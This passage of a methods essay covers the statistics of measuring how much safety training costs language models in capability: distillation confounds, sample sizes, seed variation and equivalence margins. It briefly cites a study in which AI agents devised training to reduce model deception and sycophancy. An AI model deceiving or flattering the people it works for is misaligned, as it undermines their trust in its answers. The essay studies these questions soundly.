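Even a much larger sample wouldn't show how much safety training reduces capability. Suppose a developer's old model scores 60. Its next model gains 20 points from extra computing power and loses 4 to stronger safety training, so it scores 76 and is also safer. Capability and safety rise together even though the added safety training lowered capability. Better models may also be safer because they understand more of what they are asked to do, in which case capability is improving safety.

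The safety scores don't measure safety training, either. On AgentHarm, one of the four benchmarks, an agent that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails gets credit for safety. A weak model can therefore look safe without any safety training, which would create a negative correlation between capability and safety even if safety training did not reduce capability.

### When one model's training affects another's

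All these comparisons assume that safety training one model does not affect the comparison model. This assumption is often false, because developers train models on other models' outputs (distillation). A model trained on a safety-trained assistant's answers may pick up its refusals, cautious style, and some of its weaknesses, even if the model's own developer added no safety data.

If the comparison model has inherited a share *h* of the effect, then

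measured cost = (1 − *h*) × true cost

If the comparison model already had a quarter of a true 4-point loss, the measured loss would be 3 points. Lin and colleagues' experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model may have this problem. Their baseline, the model before RLHF, had learned to chat from people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may already have had some of the effect they wanted to measure.

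Distillation can also transfer capabilities from one model to another, and safeguards can block it. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's classifiers cover attempts to extract the model's capabilities, as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that major Western AI companies suspect Chinese labs of such extraction. If the classifiers work, a rival's next model may be weaker than it would have been without them. A researcher who then compared Fable with that model would underestimate how much safety measures reduce capability, because Anthropic's measures had lowered both scores.

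Economists face the same problem when strict rules in one county push production into the next, and they often respond by choosing comparison areas farther away. The equivalent here is to choose a comparison model with published training data, such as Olmo 3. A researcher can search the data for text written by other assistants and, if there is too much, either exclude the model or remove the text and retrain.

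## How small a capability cost can a study detect?

Even with a good comparison model, a measured loss of 1 point may be due to chance, which affects a comparison in three ways. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a different score. A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. And two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples.

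A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If a study estimates a capability cost of 1 point with a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from about −1 to 3, which is compatible with a small gain, no effect or a sizeable loss.

### How many questions does a 1-point cost need?

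When two models answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a share *d* of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(*d* / *n*)

With 1,000 questions and 10% of them answered differently, that is √(0.1 / 1,000) = 0.01, or 1 point.

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. So 1,000 questions can reliably detect a loss of 2.8 points. Detecting a 1-point loss takes

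*n* = 2.8² × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800 questions

If the two models answer different questions, or a developer publishes only total scores, the researcher can't pair the answers. At 70% accuracy, each model then needs 2.8² × (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.01², or about 33,000 questions. The same formulas give the smallest loss that some common benchmarks can reliably detect, in points:

| Benchmark | Questions | Paired, 10% answered differently | Paired, 20% answered differently | Unpaired, 70% accuracy |
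|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 14.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The 10% disagreement figure may be too low. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives it as typical for a model and a version of it optimised to run more efficiently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found 17.7% disagreement on GSM8K between two copies of one model compressed in different ways. A helpful-only model and a safety-trained one have had different training, so they could easily disagree more than that.

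Kübler and colleagues' test uses only the disagreements. If safety training has no effect, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, so the test compares the actual split with what coin tosses would produce. It tests only for losses, so researchers who think a gain is possible should use the two-sided version.

### Variation between answers

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the random variation in a model's answers. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to about 7. (These figures use a variance of 1/12, which follows from Miller's stated assumptions. Miller uses 1/9 and gets 13.2 and 7.5.) More repeats would help little after that, because they don't reduce the variation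 that comes from which questions are in the test.

Scores vary most between runs on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that when nine models were run 20 times each, a model's score on the 30-question AIME24 could vary by up to 15 points. Huang and colleagues' SafeChain training lowered a model's score on that test by 10 points, which is less than the variation that reruns alone can produce.

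Some published intervals cover only this source of chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench for leaving out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably leave it out too. A single attempt at each task would give a standard error of about 6 points, and averaging repeated attempts removes only part of that. The 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable may therefore be reliable for those 66 tasks but less so for similar ones.

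### Variation between training runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined 150 checkpoints fine-tuned from two small models. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, and gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied between repeated tests of the same checkpoint, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed might have found a decrease.

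Those are safety scores, but capability scores can vary as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The researchers had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences as effects of their training data. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so that run may have damaged the model's formatting as well as its reasoning.

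*InstructReplay* (2026) describes a way of teaching a model new facts without disturbing its other behaviour. Three runs of the same training changed one model's MMLU score by −4.56, −4.56 and −0.35 points. These figures are consistent with a subset of 285 questions, which would mean the third run differs from the other two by only 12 correct answers. Some of that difference may come from scattered changes in individual answers that would average out on a longer test.

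More questions can't remove the rest, which is a real difference in ability between the trained models. If its standard deviation is *s* and each arm has *R* training runs, it adds a standard error of √(2*s*² / *R*) however long the test is. With *s* at 1 point and one run per arm, that is 1.4 points, so even an endless test couldn't reliably detect a loss below 4 points. Detecting a loss of δ takes at least

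*R* = 2 × (2.8*s* / δ)²

runs per arm. Published estimates of *s* differ enormously. Among the lowest are those in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026). *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), about a model that learns from its own answers, is in the middle, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), about AI agents that design training for other models, has some of the highest.

| Source and test | Standard deviation over three runs (points) | Runs per arm to detect a 1-point loss |
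|---|---|---|
| *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, MMLU | 0.15 | 1 |
| *On-Policy Self-Training*, GSM8K | 1.2 | 23 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 4.4 | about 300 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym*, code | 6.9 | about 740 |

These figures are only rough guides. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be from half the estimate to six times it, and on short tests part of the estimated variation comes from scattered changes in answers. Even so, a researcher can't assume that one run per arm is enough, and most of the experiments on safety training described earlier had only one run per arm.

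Using the same seed in both arms doesn't rule out training randomness as the cause of a difference between them, because the same random choices may affect training on different text differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say it does in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they used the same seed to fine-tune each of eight models on harmful data and on matched harmless data. Elsewhere they acknowledge that their confidence intervals, which come from resampling the questions, leave out variation between seeds.

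### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean no cost

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A small study can miss a large effect, so a nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failings, such as deception and sycophancy. Each method had to pass a capability check with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the starting model's. IFEval scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed. The researchers explain that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail, so the check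 could rule out a collapse but couldn't show that capability was unchanged.

A paired test would have been more sensitive. A 10-point fall on 200 prompts is a net loss of 20 answers. If a model lost 30 and gained 10, chance would produce a split that uneven only about twice in 1,000 tries. (Without a placebo arm, the fall could still come from fine-tuning in general.)

A researcher needs an equivalence test to show that a capability cost is negligible. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss as large as the margin and the other against a gain that large.

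Suppose the margin is 2 points, the measured loss is 0.5 and the models disagree on 10% of questions:

| Questions | Standard error | 90% interval for the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 0.22 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Equivalent, with a small but real loss |

All three studies measured the same loss, but the smallest study's result would traditionally have been reported as "no significant difference". If the true difference is zero, a study needs about 2,100 questions for 80% power to show that the difference is within 2 points, and about 8,600 to show that it is within 1 point. Singh publishes tables of required sample sizes for many benchmarks, but his formula gives only 60% power for this two-sided test, which has to rule out both a loss and a gain. Researchers therefore need about 40% more questions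 than he lists. His formula is right for a developer who only wants to rule out a loss.

If a study does only one training run per arm, a successful equivalence test shows only that those two models are equivalent. To support a claim about the training method, the study needs a standard error that includes variation between runs.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data and says that they only exclude larger effects and don't establish equivalence. A wide margin can make the test too easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. All 12 models tested counted as equally good in both languages, including four with statistically detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points, which few developers would call negligible as a capability cost.

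Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none was based on a numerical margin set in advance. He also found that total scores can stay similar even when many individual answers change. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

### Related questions and multiple benchmarks

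The formulas above assume independent questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. To compare two models, a researcher should add up the differences within each passage and treat passages as the independent units. Rewordings of the same question should be grouped in the same way. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked 30 questions in six wordings each and counted them as 30 independent questions, not 180. Kaplan also compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. A capability study could use the same check to find out whether its intervals are too narrow.

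Testing more skills raises the chance of a false alarm. If safety training has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To limit this risk, *NOLLI* uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. If a developer instead wants to show equivalence on all 20 tests, the chance of passing them all is only about 1%, even if every true difference is zero and each test has 80% power.

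One solution is to choose an average score as the main outcome before the study begins. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the standard deviation over three runs was as high as 0.9 points on single tests but only 0.1 on the average of ten. The runs shared the first 90% of their training, so separate runs would probably vary more. But an average can hide a loss confined to one skill. Kaplan found that a model's overall score barely changed even though fine-tuning had clearly altered two of the seven traits he measured. Researchers should therefore also report the individual tests, corrected for multiple comparisons.

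### Saturated tests and unmeasured skills

A study can miss a substantial loss if its test is easy for both models. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), fall by 0.2 on every question. If all the questions are equally hard, a score of 70% drops by 4.4 points and a score of 97% by only 0.6. An unpaired study would need about six times as many questions to detect the loss on the easier test. Qwen3-14B scored about 97% on GSM8K in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. Scores this high have little room to vary, so we can infer little about harder mathematics from that stability. Chen and colleagues excluded safety tests on which the starting model scored 90% or more, and the same rule would make sense for capability tests.

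A study can't detect a loss in a skill it doesn't test, however many questions it uses. Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, and they acknowledge that their methods may have harmed other abilities. Domingues and colleagues tested science, mathematics and instruction following. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's average on these three tests rose by 1 point, but the share of its answers that judges rated coherent fell by 26.5 points. The training data were harmful, so safety training didn't cause this drop, but it shows that three capability tests can miss a large loss. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Models they trained on multiple-choice science questions got better at the task, but some began answering unrelated requests with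 a single letter.

Choosing skills at random would put a limit on the share of harmed skills a study could miss. If a researcher drew 20 skills at random from a long list and could be certain that safety training had harmed none of them, the training might still have harmed up to 14% of the list, at 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to the usual test suites, because researchers choose their benchmarks for convenience and familiarity.
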